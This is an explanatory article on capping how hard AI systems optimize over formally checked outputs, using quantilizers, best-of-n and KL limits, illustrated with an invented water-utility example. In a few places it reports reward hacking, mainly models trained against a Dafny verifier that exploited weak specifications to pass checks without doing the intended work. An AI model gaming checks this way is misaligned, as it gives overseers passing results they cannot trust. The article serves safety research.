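# Setting optimization budgets from base-rate harm and required task performance

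## What is an optimization budget, and why would formally checked outputs need one?

An optimization budget is a limit on how hard an AI system may search for outputs that score well. AI safety researchers proposed such limits because a search for the highest score can turn up an output that scores well but does damage nobody thought to penalize. To set a budget, people choose a source of outputs they already trust, such as the work of careful engineers, and don't allow the system to make any output more than a fixed number of times as likely as that source does. The budget is measured in bits, one for each doubling in likelihood, so a limit of 2 is one bit and a limit of 1,024 is ten.

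Formal verification means proving, in a form a machine can check, that software meets a written specification. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample. But it covers only what the specification includes, so the case for giving formally checked outputs an optimization budget rests on the harms the specification's writers left out.

### The guaranteed-safe design

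*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, gave its name to the plan to make AI safe through formal checking. The British research agency ARIA built its Safeguarded AI programme around the same plan. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that an output satisfies the specification, given the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. The AI system can remain a black box because how it arrived at the output makes no difference.

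Each part can be weak or strong. The paper grades verifiers from 0 (no guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read) and counts only grades 8 and up as strong. It grades specifications from 0 to 7, where 7 would encode everything that humans might want in every context. Engineers routinely write much narrower specifications, such as requiring that a robot avoid collisions or that a controller keep a machine inside a safe region. Specifications get harder to write as the task becomes more open-ended. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model and a definition of harm, and people disagree about borderline cases.

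Errors in the world model also weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe over n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and n is 10,000, that probability is about 99%. This leaves a risk of up to 1%, not counting any risk from an incomplete specification.

### How an output can pass and still do harm

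Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and writes a specification requiring only that the result be in order and free of duplicates. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof of that would be sound. The programmer forgot to require that the result contain the same items as the input.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a case in which a language model wrote a specification for a function that swaps the case of letters and leaves every other character alone. The specification covered only lowercase input, and even then it allowed any capital letter as the result, not just the matching one. The verifier reported no errors. It also accepts the specification "ensures true", which every program meets.

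Ordinary verification would not catch this, because the usual tools establish that code satisfies a specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what people wanted (*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, 2026). Getting the specification right is slow even for experts. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that a team of mathematicians spent a month stating one key theorem in the proof language Lean before proving any of it.

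Language models can write specifications faster, but not yet reliably. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.89 for writing checks that run, 0.63 for checks that hold on correct programs, and 0.26 for checks strong enough to reject buggy ones. That model is old, and newer ones may well do better. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, likewise reports that translations from ordinary language into formal language tend to have good syntax but capture the meaning poorly, so a proof based on them may give false assurance.

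An incomplete specification is a modest problem when the outputs come from people trying to do the job, since they rarely return an empty list even if the specification would accept one. Optimization makes such outputs more likely. Tan trained open models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work over several turns, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs differ in tasks and method, so the gap between 58% and 31% doesn't measure the amount of cheating, and the specifications came from programming exercises, not from safety engineers. Still,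 the results are direct evidence that training models to pass a check leads them to exploit its gaps.

Optimization pressure can also arise after the check, when many outputs pass and the system picks the one with the best score. Suppose an AI proposes patches for the control software of a water utility. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists water supply among the critical infrastructure its methods could protect. A verifier checks each patch against a specification for tank levels and chlorine dosing, and the system ranks the passing patches by their simulated electricity bills. If the specification omits pressure surges, a patch that abruptly switches the pumps on and off to follow electricity prices would pass and save the most money, but it would occasionally burst a water main. Hardly any engineer would write such a patch, but the system would choose it because it ranks patches by cost.

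This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a proxy measure can track what people care about in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes for the proxy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this problem. It requires that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that optimization can stop at that point. A utility would benefit from this rule if it installed the first passing patch, but ranking the passing patches by cost reintroduces the optimization pressure.

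The harmful patches might score badly, and ranking would then make the utility safer. People can seldom know beforehand whether they will, because the designers of the score usually miss the same harms that the specification's writers missed. A budget therefore guards against the worst case, in which all the harmful patches rank at the top.

### Counting selection in bits

The base distribution is the trusted reference. It gives the probability of each patch that careful engineers, or a model that nobody has optimized, would write for a given job. Discarding the patches that fail the formal check leaves the checked base distribution, and the share that passes is the pass rate, v. If v is 10%, each passing patch becomes ten times as likely as it was before the check, which amounts to log2(10) ≈ 3.3 bits. The budget doesn't include these bits, because it is measured from the checked base distribution.

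Write P(y) for the probability of an output y in the checked base distribution and Q(y) for the probability that the system produces it. A selection budget of k bits is the requirement that

Q(y) ≤ 2^k × P(y) for every output y.

With k = 3, no patch may be more than 8 times as likely as it is under the trusted source, and a patch the trusted source would never produce stays impossible.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer, a system that respects such a cap by construction. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, a quantilizer sorts the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent. *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof that if the quantilizer keeps the top fraction q, no action becomes more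 than 1/q times as likely. The quantilizer thus uses log2(1/q) bits: 1 bit for the top half, 3.3 bits for the top 10%, and 6.6 bits for the top 1%. The random choice is essential because a system that took the single best patch from the top 1% would produce that patch every time, however rare it was among the engineers. Taylor also proved that the expected harm from relying on a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that from relying on the base distribution.

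Best-of-n is a simpler related method that AI developers use in practice. It draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the probability that best-of-n produces a given output y. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, a single draw produces y with probability P(y) = F − G, and best-of-n produces it with probability F^n − G^n. Since F and G lie between 0 and 1, F^n − G^n is at most n × (F − G). So best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as a single draw does, and it uses at most log2(n) bits.

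Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a top-1% quantilizer, 6.6 bits, but it distributes the selection differently. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses the formula n × u^(n−1) for the factor by which the probability of an output at percentile u increases. That factor is about 37 at the 99th percentile and comes near 100 only at the very top. The best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% roughly 37% of the time.

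KL divergence measures the same departure from the base by averaging log2(Q(y)/P(y)) over the outputs the system produces. A top-1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of 6.6 bits, because each output it produces has become 100 times as likely. Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n as ln(n) − (n − 1)/n nats, which for n = 100 is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound, not the exact value those papers assumed. With two equally likely outputs, the true value never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

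KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low even when a system makes a rare harmful output far more likely. Suppose the checked base distribution contains a harmful patch with probability one in a billion, and a system produces that patch a tenth of the time and otherwise copies the base. Its KL divergence is only about 2.5 bits, well under the quantilizer's 6.6, yet the harmful patch has become a hundred million times as likely. A KL budget of 3 bits would permit this system, whereas a selection budget of 6.6 bits would cap the patch's probability at one in ten million. This matters in practice because the common methods for aligning language models, as Beirami and colleagues describe them, penalize KL divergence but don't limit how many times more likely any single output can become.

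Both measures belong to the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α. The Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergence of best-of-n for any α. As α goes to infinity, the bound becomes log(n), which agrees with the cap above.

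### The water utility in numbers

The utility's case needs five numbers. All of them are invented, and no real utility or AI system stands behind them.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions, each of which installs one patch | N | 10,000 |
| Tolerated probability of at least one serious harm over all N decisions | δ | 1% |
| Base harm rate: probability that one draw from the checked base distribution causes serious harm | h | one in a billion |
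| Base success rate: share of checked base patches that do the job well enough | s0 | 0.5% |
| Required success rate | s* | 80% |

If the utility installed 10,000 patches drawn from the checked base distribution without selection, the chance of serious harm would be about one in 100,000, a thousandth of what the utility tolerates. But 199 out of 200 patches would not do the job. Selection raises the share of patches that work, but in the worst case it also raises the share of harmful ones by as much as the budget allows.

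The budget's ceiling is the largest number of bits that keeps the probability of any serious harm over 10,000 patches within 1%, and its floor is the smallest number that raises the success rate from 0.5% to 80%. If the floor is below the ceiling, the utility can choose a budget between them. Otherwise, no budget meets both requirements, and something other than the budget has to change.

### What already works and what is theory

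Programs that write code together with a proof exist and are improving. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications and asked for verified code. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The team also inspected a sample of the specifications by hand and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) has since trained models against a live verifier, on tasks that include 500 built from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems from real software projects. Amazon has verified its authorization language Cedar, as Tan notes. Best-of-n is also widely used, and Beirami and colleagues find very good trade-offs with n below 1,000, or under 10 bits.

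World models are much further behind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and calls them challenging to construct. For AI agents, which act in many steps, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found only one approach with demonstrated use in production, which is to have monitors check actions while the agent runs. The monitors' guarantees extend one or a few steps ahead.

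Carey trained approximate quantilizers on three simple games, so LessWrong's *Quantilization* page is a little too harsh in describing the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. Agents that maximized the stated reward gamed it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of human players in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Carey's networks only approximated the distribution that the proof describes, so the proven cap did not strictly hold for them.

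Nobody appears to have combined the parts into a system that formally checks outputs and then selects among them under a cap derived from a harm rate. For now, the capped selection step consists of Taylor's proof and some arithmetic that requires a value for h.

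## How does a tolerated harm probability become a number of bits?

Early work on quantilizers left the size of the selection budget to the user. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold as a parameter and leaves open when an agent could adapt it itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose the acceptable level of risk. It compares the setting to a knob that seems to improve performance as people turn it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly all at once. The formula for the ceiling gives a stopping point to anyone who can supply h, N and δ.

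### The ceiling, step by step

Let c(y) be the probability that output y causes serious harm if the utility installs it. For most patches this is zero or very close to it. The base harm rate is the average of c(y) over the checked base distribution:

h = Σ P(y) × c(y).

The system's own harm probability for one decision is the same sum with Q(y) in place of P(y). The budget keeps Q(y) at or below 2^k × P(y), and c(y) is never negative, so each term in the sum grows by a factor of at most 2^k. The total can therefore grow by no more than that:

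harm per decision = Σ Q(y) × c(y) ≤ 2^k × h.

The next step goes from one decision to N. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are related. If each harmful output does its damage alone, the probability of any serious harm is therefore at most N × 2^k × h. (Harms that build up over several decisions need a different calculation.) Requiring this to stay within δ and solving for k gives the ceiling:

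k ≤ log2(δ / (N × h)).

For the water utility, N × h is 10,000 times one in a billion, or one in 100,000. Dividing the tolerated 1% by that gives 1,000, and log2(1,000) is 9.97, or about 10 bits. Exactly 10 bits would multiply the harm rate by 1,024 and raise the bound to 1.02%, so a utility that treats 1% as a strict limit would use a top-0.1% quantilizer or best-of-1000, which multiply the harm rate by at most 1,000.

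Adding up the probabilities overestimates the total risk only slightly here. If the 10,000 decisions were independent and each had a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the exact chance of at least one harm would be 0.995%, compared with a sum of 1%. The gap widens when δ is large, but the sum never underestimates the risk.

With N and δ fixed at the utility's values, the ceiling depends on h as follows.

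| Base harm rate (h) | Ceiling | Narrowest quantilizer | Largest best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0 bits | no selection | n = 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.3 bits | top 10% | n = 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 6.6 bits | top 1% | n = 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 bits | top 0.1% | n = 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 13.3 bits | top 0.01% | n = 10,000 |

Doubling h lowers the ceiling by one bit, as does doubling N or halving δ. A tenfold change in any of them moves the ceiling by 3.3 bits. If the utility put h at one in a billion when it was really one in a million, it would calculate a ceiling of 10 bits when the true ceiling was zero, and using all 10 bits would allow about ten serious harms over the deployment. If N × h is larger than δ, the ceiling is negative. Even N unselected patches would then exceed the tolerated risk, so the utility would have to find a better source of patches,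 install fewer of them or accept more risk.

A quantilizer can reach the ceiling in the worst case. Suppose every harmful patch ranks in the top 0.1% by score. A top-0.1% quantilizer keeps all of them and discards the other 99.9% of patches, so harmful patches become exactly 1,000 times as common and the chance of a serious harm over the whole deployment is 1%. If harm is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer discards harmful and harmless patches in equal proportion. The harm rate then stays at one in a billion, and the chance of a serious harm over the deployment is one in 100,000.

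### Costs that vary in size

Besides a probability, c(y) in the first step can be any non-negative cost, such as the repair bill that follows from a patch. By the same inequality, the expected cost under the system is at most 2^k times the expected cost under the base. This proves Taylor's cost bound, in which the multiplier is 1/q.

The bound lets people set a ceiling for damage that varies in size, where a yes-or-no definition of serious harm would throw information away. Suppose patches from the checked base distribution lead to unforeseen repairs costing 2 cents each on average, with most patches costing nothing and a few costing thousands of dollars. Over 10,000 patches that comes to $200. If the utility will accept an expected repair bill of $20,000, it can let the cost grow a hundredfold, which allows 6.6 bits. The general formula is

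k ≤ log2(C / (N × c̄)),

where C is the total expected cost that people will accept and c̄ is the average cost of one base draw. A utility worried about both burst mains and ordinary repair bills would calculate both ceilings and use the lower one, here 6.6 bits.

Expected cost is easier to add up than the probability of harm because expectations add exactly, so the formula doesn't overcount when several patches fail. But an expected bill of $20,000 could mean a 1% chance of a $2 million bill, so people who mainly fear a rare, very large loss should also limit its probability.

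### Why quantilizing makes the best use of the cap

Many selection rules respect a given ratio cap. Taylor proved that the quantilizer is the best of these rules if people know nothing about the hidden cost beyond its average under the base.

Suppose a rule makes one patch t times as likely as the base does. If the hidden cost lies entirely in that patch, the average cost is the patch's probability times its cost, so it is t times as high under the rule as under the base. A rule's worst-case cost multiplier is therefore the largest ratio, over all patches, of the rule's probability to the base's. A rule can guarantee a multiplier below 1/q only if it keeps every such ratio below 1/q.

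Suppose no output's probability may exceed 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. The highest average score then comes from giving the top-scoring output as much probability as this cap allows, then doing the same for the next-highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This uses exactly the top fraction q of the base distribution, so the result is a quantilizer.

For example, suppose the base produces four patches with these probabilities and scores, and the cap is 2 bits, or a factor of 4.

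| Patch | Score | Base probability | Top-25% quantilizer | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | 20% | 18.5% |
| B | 3 | 15% | 60% | 40.5% |
| C | 2 | 40% | 20% | 38.4% |
| D | 1 | 40% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Average score | | 2.15 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The quantilizer gives patches A and B four times their base probability and gives the remaining 20% to C. Best-of-4 has the same cap but stays below it, because it sometimes draws four poor patches. It scores 3.9 on average, compared with 4.2 for the quantilizer. This loss is small, and best-of-n may still be more convenient because it needs only n draws and no estimate of where the top 25% begins.

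The theorem concerns the average score, which may differ from how well the patches work. It also stops applying once people know more about the cost. If engineers had good reason to think that the highest scores came mostly from simulator errors, they could discard the top hundredth of the quantilizer's range and do better than the quantilizer. The theorem compares rules only at a given cap, so it can't be used to choose the cap.

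### When unmodelled value can be positive

The cost bound fails if costs can be negative, because multiplying a negative cost by a larger probability makes the total smaller. Carey worked out how this affects the guarantee when the true value of an output is its score plus an unmodelled part, which covers everything people care about that the score omits. People know that the unmodelled part averages no worse than a loss of L under the base distribution. The guarantee depends on how good or bad the unmodelled part can be for a single output.

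If the unmodelled part can be as bad as you like but never better than some limit b, the quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Its average true value is at least its average score minus

L/q + b × (1 − q)/q.

Taylor's original result is the case b = 0, in which an output can be worse than its score suggests but never better. Suppose the unmodelled loss averages $1 per patch under the base. With b = 0, a top-1% quantilizer loses at most $100 per patch on average. If some patches may also bring unmodelled benefits of up to $50, the bound rises to $5,050. The same $1 average loss could then come from 99% of patches each bringing an unmodelled $50 benefit and 1% each causing an unmodelled $5,050 loss. If the loss-causing patches also have the highest scores, the quantilizer selects only them.

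This guarantee also suggests a way to choose q when the score and the hidden loss are in the same units. With b = 0 and L = $1, narrowing the selection from the top 1% to the top 0.5% raises the possible loss from $100 to $200 per patch, so the average score would have to rise by more than $100 to justify the change. If no narrowing raises the average score by more than it raises the possible loss, the best q is 1, which means imitating the base.

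The answer changes if the unmodelled part can be arbitrarily good but no worse than a loss of b. Picking the highest-scoring output then guarantees the top score minus b, imitation guarantees the base's average score minus L, and the better of these guarantees beats quantilizing's. The base average no longer limits the losses among the outputs that a quantilizer keeps. Those outputs could all carry the full loss of b while an enormous hidden benefit among the discarded outputs kept the base's average loss within L. The quantilizer would then lose as much as a plain optimizer and get a lower score. A patch for the display in the utility's lobby might fit this case, since the worst result is a blank screen and there is little reason to limit the search.

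Carey proves that if the unmodelled part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any departure from the base could shift probability from outputs with large hidden benefits to outputs with large hidden losses. MIRI notes a related warning from Taylor's paper that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

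The ceiling formula still holds because it counts only harm. The probability that a patch causes serious harm is never below zero, so the condition for Taylor's bound is always met. Subtracting benefits from harms can violate that condition. Suppose patches from the base cause one burst main in a million installations and prevent another one in a million. The net burst rate is zero, and 1,000 times zero is zero, so the utility could apparently use any budget. But a top-0.1% quantilizer might select all the patches that cause bursts and none that prevent them, and bursts would then follow one installation in a thousand. The harm rate in the formula must therefore count the bursts that patches cause, without subtracting the ones they prevent.

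Carey also proves that a rule loses every guarantee of this kind if it gives any probability to an output that the base never produces. This matters for methods that add an imitation bonus to the score and then choose the single output with the highest total. When there are very many possible outputs, each has almost no probability under the base, so choosing any single output makes it enormously more likely than it was. The imitation bonus discourages strange choices but doesn't cap this increase.

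### The formal check also uses bits

The formula needs the harm rate among outputs that pass the formal check. People are more likely to have a rate for all the outputs that the source produces, since that is what records of past work usually cover. Let g be the share of raw outputs that are both harmful and able to pass. Discarding everything that fails makes each passing output 1/v times as likely, so

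h = g / v.

Suppose one raw patch in a billion is both harmful and passes the check, and the pass rate v is 1%. Then h is one in ten million, and the utility's ceiling falls from 10 bits to 3.3. Selecting for patches that pass uses the other 6.6 bits, which is log2(1/v), or log2(100). If the utility kept its 10-bit budget, its bound on the probability of serious harm would be about 100%, instead of the 1% it had agreed to tolerate.

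The check also removes harmful outputs, so whether it helps or hurts depends on how the pass rate among harmful outputs compares with the overall pass rate, v. If a is the share of harmful raw outputs that pass, the check changes the ceiling by log2(v/a) bits compared with using the raw distribution unchecked. In the example, suppose one raw patch in ten million is harmful. Since one in a billion is harmful and passes, a is 1%, the same as v. The check rejects 99% of the harmful patches but also 99% of the rest, so a passing patch is exactly as likely to be harmful as a raw one.

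If the check had rejected the same 99% of harmful patches but passed 90% of patches overall, h would be 1.1 in a billion and the ceiling 9.8 bits. A budget setter should therefore ask why outputs fail. Proof attempts often fail for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the verifier running out of time. If harmful and harmless patches time out equally often, the timeouts cancel out in the formula. If the harmful patches are short and simple enough for the verifier to finish, the timeouts reject only harmless patches, which raises h.

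The conversion from g to h also assumes that passing patches keep the relative proportions they had in the base. This is true if the system draws patches from the base and discards the ones that fail, but not if it uses a model trained to pass the check. Training can raise the probability of some passing outputs far more than others, as happened with the models that exploited weak Dafny specifications. You therefore can't infer from such a model's pass rate how many bits the training used.

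### What a cap on KL divergence allows

Since developers usually limit KL divergence, it would be convenient to set the budget in that unit. It is possible to calculate how much harm a KL budget permits. To raise the probability of harm from h to p with the smallest possible KL divergence, a system multiplies the probability of every harmful output by p/h and scales all the others down evenly. Its KL divergence in bits is then

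p × log2(p/h) + (1 − p) × log2((1 − p)/(1 − h)).

Any system with harm probability p has at least this much KL divergence. The highest harm probability that a KL budget allows is therefore the largest p that satisfies the formula. The following comparison with a ratio cap sets h at one in a billion.

| Size of the cap | Most harm per decision under a ratio cap | Most harm per decision under a KL cap |
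|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 in a billion | 4% |
| 3 bits | 8 in a billion | 12% |
| 10 bits | 1 in a million | 37% |

With a KL budget of one bit, the probability of harm could be as high as 4% per decision, so the utility would have to allow for about 400 harmful patches in 10,000. The system may do less damage than that, but the budget doesn't serve its purpose, which is to rule out that much harm.

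To keep its total risk within 1%, the utility needs a harm probability of at most one in a million for each decision. The formula gives 5.9 millionths of a nat as the KL cap that would guarantee this. (One nat is about 1.44 bits.) A system under this cap could hardly differ from the base. The cap would also forbid best-of-1000, which already meets the harm target because it makes no output more than 1,000 times as likely. The KL divergence of best-of-1000 can be as high as 5.9 nats, a million times the cap. A cap loose enough to permit it would also permit systems that cause harm in almost a third of their decisions.

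Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, approximate the KL divergence of a system that copies the base model except for producing one rare output a small fraction α of the time. The divergence is about α × ln(α/P(y)) nats, provided that α is much larger than the output's base probability P(y). A KL limit can therefore protect against an output that is improbable enough under the base model. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that would get unusually high scores from a reward model, which scores outputs in place of human judges. The best string they found had a probability of about e^−1340 under the base model. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only two or three hundredths of a point, so a KL penalty would easily discourage a system from relying on that string. But people who set a budget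 have to consider the combined probability of all harmful outputs. Millions of differently worded patches might share the same dangerous pump schedule, and their total probability can be one in a billion even if each one alone is almost impossible.

### When errors in the score have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues prove a stronger result about KL limits, for scores that can occasionally be wrong by a very large amount. If the score has a heavy tail under the base distribution, a system can reach an average score as high as you like while its KL divergence stays as close to zero as you like. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are an example.

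Their construction raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to m/t, which adds at least about m to the average score. Suppose the base probability of scoring above t is 1/t³, and let t be one million and m be 10. The probability of scoring above a million rises from 10^−18 to 10^−5 and the average rises by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail fell exponentially, as e^−t, the same increase in the average would require about 10 nats, and a higher threshold wouldn't reduce that. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and receive a score for the finished text.

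If the heavy tail comes from errors in the score and true value has a light tail, almost all of this gain is false. The average true value ends up no higher than the base's, even as the measured score grows without limit. This is known as catastrophic Goodhart. It is "catastrophic" because optimization loses all its benefit; the theorem doesn't predict physical harm. But the same mathematics applies to damage. If repair bills have a heavy tail under the base distribution, no KL cap above zero limits the expected repair bill.

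A ratio cap stops this construction, since multiplying a probability by 10^13 would take 43 bits. Taylor's bound still applies, so a 10-bit budget can raise the expected repair bill at most 1,024-fold, whatever the shape of the tail. But the cap doesn't ensure that the selected outputs are good. Kwa and colleagues also study systems that choose at random among all outputs scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs falls back to that of the base. This happens because the highest scores come mostly from otherwise ordinary outputs with huge errors. A utility in this position would take on more risk with each extra bit, and eventually its outputs would be no better on average than the base.

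The opposite happens when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The average true value then grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that true value itself has no upper limit and the tail of the errors falls fast enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the effect depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure, and that long tails favour cases where optimizing the measure works against the goal.

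The seriousness of this problem for a budget setter depends on how the errors are distributed in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores of the realistic texts looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers found no extreme scores when they searched for high-scoring strings, but they covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Both reward models are small and old by current standards, and a simulator that estimates electricity bills might make quite different errors.

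The theorem also proves only that there are low-KL systems with high scores and no real benefit. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training would find them. They think it more likely that, with only a penalty on KL divergence, both the score and the divergence would keep growing, possibly along with true value. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL cap, because once the average score is high, a system can gain more by making its rare errors larger and letting its other outputs get worse. They base this argument on a toy model and don't prove it.

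Light tails aren't enough for safety either, because the reassuring results also assume that errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues believe this assumption fails in practice, and they give an example. Suppose true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ordinary outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average, the score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. For all other outputs, the score is exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary outputs with large positive errors. The better ordinary outputs need smaller errors to pass the threshold, so the average true value of the selected outputs levels off at about one standard deviation above the base's, however high the threshold goes. Kwa and colleagues therefore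 go too far when they conclude that the benefit of selection disappears as the threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues suggest using a bounded or light-tailed score to prevent the catastrophic case. A bounded score also helps in setting a budget because it turns a KL penalty into a ratio cap. A system that exactly maximizes its average score minus β times its KL divergence in nats multiplies each output's base probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If scores lie between 0 and R, no output can become more than e^(R/β) times as likely. The utility's limit of 1,000 corresponds to 6.9 nats, so with scores between 0 and 1, any β of at least 0.145 would stay within the limit. But clipping the score to fit a range can create other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system that would stop responding to very large gains and losses if its reward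 were capped.

The calculation holds for the exact optimum, which training only approximates. A trained model might make some rare patch far more than 1,000 times as likely without anyone noticing, since a sample of its outputs would seldom include that patch. Best-of-1000 avoids this problem because its cap depends only on the number of draws. The utility can draw patches from the untrained source, discard those that fail the check, and choose among 1,000 that pass. This keeps it within the limit however flawed the score is.

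## How does the number of decisions change the budget?

The ceiling formula divides the tolerated harm by N, so a longer deployment leaves less room for selection in each decision. A single patch may be enough to burst a main, but the budget needs to be much smaller if mains burst only after the utility has installed two or more patches that would have been harmless separately.

### Harm from single outputs

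If each harmful patch acts alone, the formula applies unchanged. The utility's budget falls from 10 bits at 10,000 patches to 3.3 bits at a million. It reaches zero at ten million, because that many unselected patches already carry a 1% chance of serious harm.

With best-of-n, the utility can install a harmful patch only if it has drawn one. At a base harm rate of one in a billion, the probability that ten million draws include a harmful patch is at most 1%. So the utility can draw ten million checked patches over the whole deployment, whether it uses 1,000 for each of 10,000 jobs or ten for each of a million.

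It can also divide the draws unevenly. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 jobs are routine and 1,000 are hard. Drawing 32 patches for each routine job (5 bits) takes 288,000 draws and leaves about 9,700 for each hard job (13.2 bits). Cutting the routine jobs to a single draw each would raise the hard jobs only to 13.3 bits. The first few bits for any job take few draws, but each further bit doubles the job's draws and its risk.

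The utility doesn't have to decide in advance how to divide the draws among jobs. It can keep drawing for a job until some patch scores well enough, as long as the running total stays under ten million. Draws for jobs with a higher harm rate use up more of the total, so a draw for the pump controls that is ten times as likely to be harmful counts as ten draws.

### Harm from combinations

Suppose one checked patch in 3.2 million makes the pumps start faster, another one in 3.2 million raises the pressure at night, and a main bursts only if the utility installs both kinds. Over 10,000 unselected patches, the chance of a burst main is about one in 100,000, the same as in the single-patch case. But if both kinds rank in the top 0.1% for saving electricity, a 10-bit quantilizer makes each of them 1,000 times as likely. The utility would install about three patches of each kind on average, and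 the chance of a burst main would be about 92%. Testing patches one at a time would not reveal the danger, because neither kind does damage alone.

The budget fails here because the ratios multiply across patches. If each patch can become 2^k times as likely, a particular pair can become 2^k × 2^k = 2^(2k) times as likely, and a particular sequence of N patches can become 2^(Nk) times as likely, for a total of Nk bits. For example, drawing 1,000 candidates for each of two jobs gives a million possible pairs.

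Let H be the expected number of harmful combinations in a deployment without selection, which is usually close to the probability of any harm when such combinations are rare. If a harmful combination consists of m outputs, selection can raise H by a factor of at most 2^(mk). The ceiling for each decision is therefore

k ≤ log2(δ / H) / m.

This assumes that the patches the base would produce for one job don't depend on what the utility installed for earlier jobs. With H at one in 100,000 and δ at 1%, the ceiling falls quickly as m grows.

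| Outputs needed for harm (m) | Ceiling per decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits |
| 2 | 5 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit |
| 100 | 0.1 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.001 bits |

In the last row, harm depends on the whole sequence, so the same 10 bits must cover all 10,000 decisions, which leaves 0.001 bits per decision. With that budget, a patch can be at most 0.07% more likely than under the base, and a quantilizer could discard only the worst 0.07% of patches. Since the cap applies to good patches too, the share of patches that do the job could rise from 0.5% to at most 0.50035%, which would make selection practically useless.

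When every bit counts toward one shared total, each bit adds the same risk whichever job the utility uses it for, so the utility should use it where it improves performance most. In the single-output case, by contrast, the tenth bit for a job adds hundreds of times as much risk as the first. If all the jobs are alike, spreading the bits evenly usually works best, because the first bit of selection tends to improve performance more than later ones.

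### Quantilizers in repeated games

MIRI reports a related finding by Taylor, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent faces the same kind of choice many times. This can happen simply because the probability ratios multiply across rounds. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% in each of ten rounds can make a particular sequence of choices ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the hidden cost depends on the sequence, the base's average cost is then almost no guide to the quantilizer's. If the hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each round, the single-round bound applies to every round, and the total is at most ten times the base's.

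One way around the problem is to treat a whole run as a single choice. Carey does this for games with many moves by defining an action as a complete policy for playing and its score as the return over the whole episode. The cap then covers the whole run, however the harms from different moves combine.
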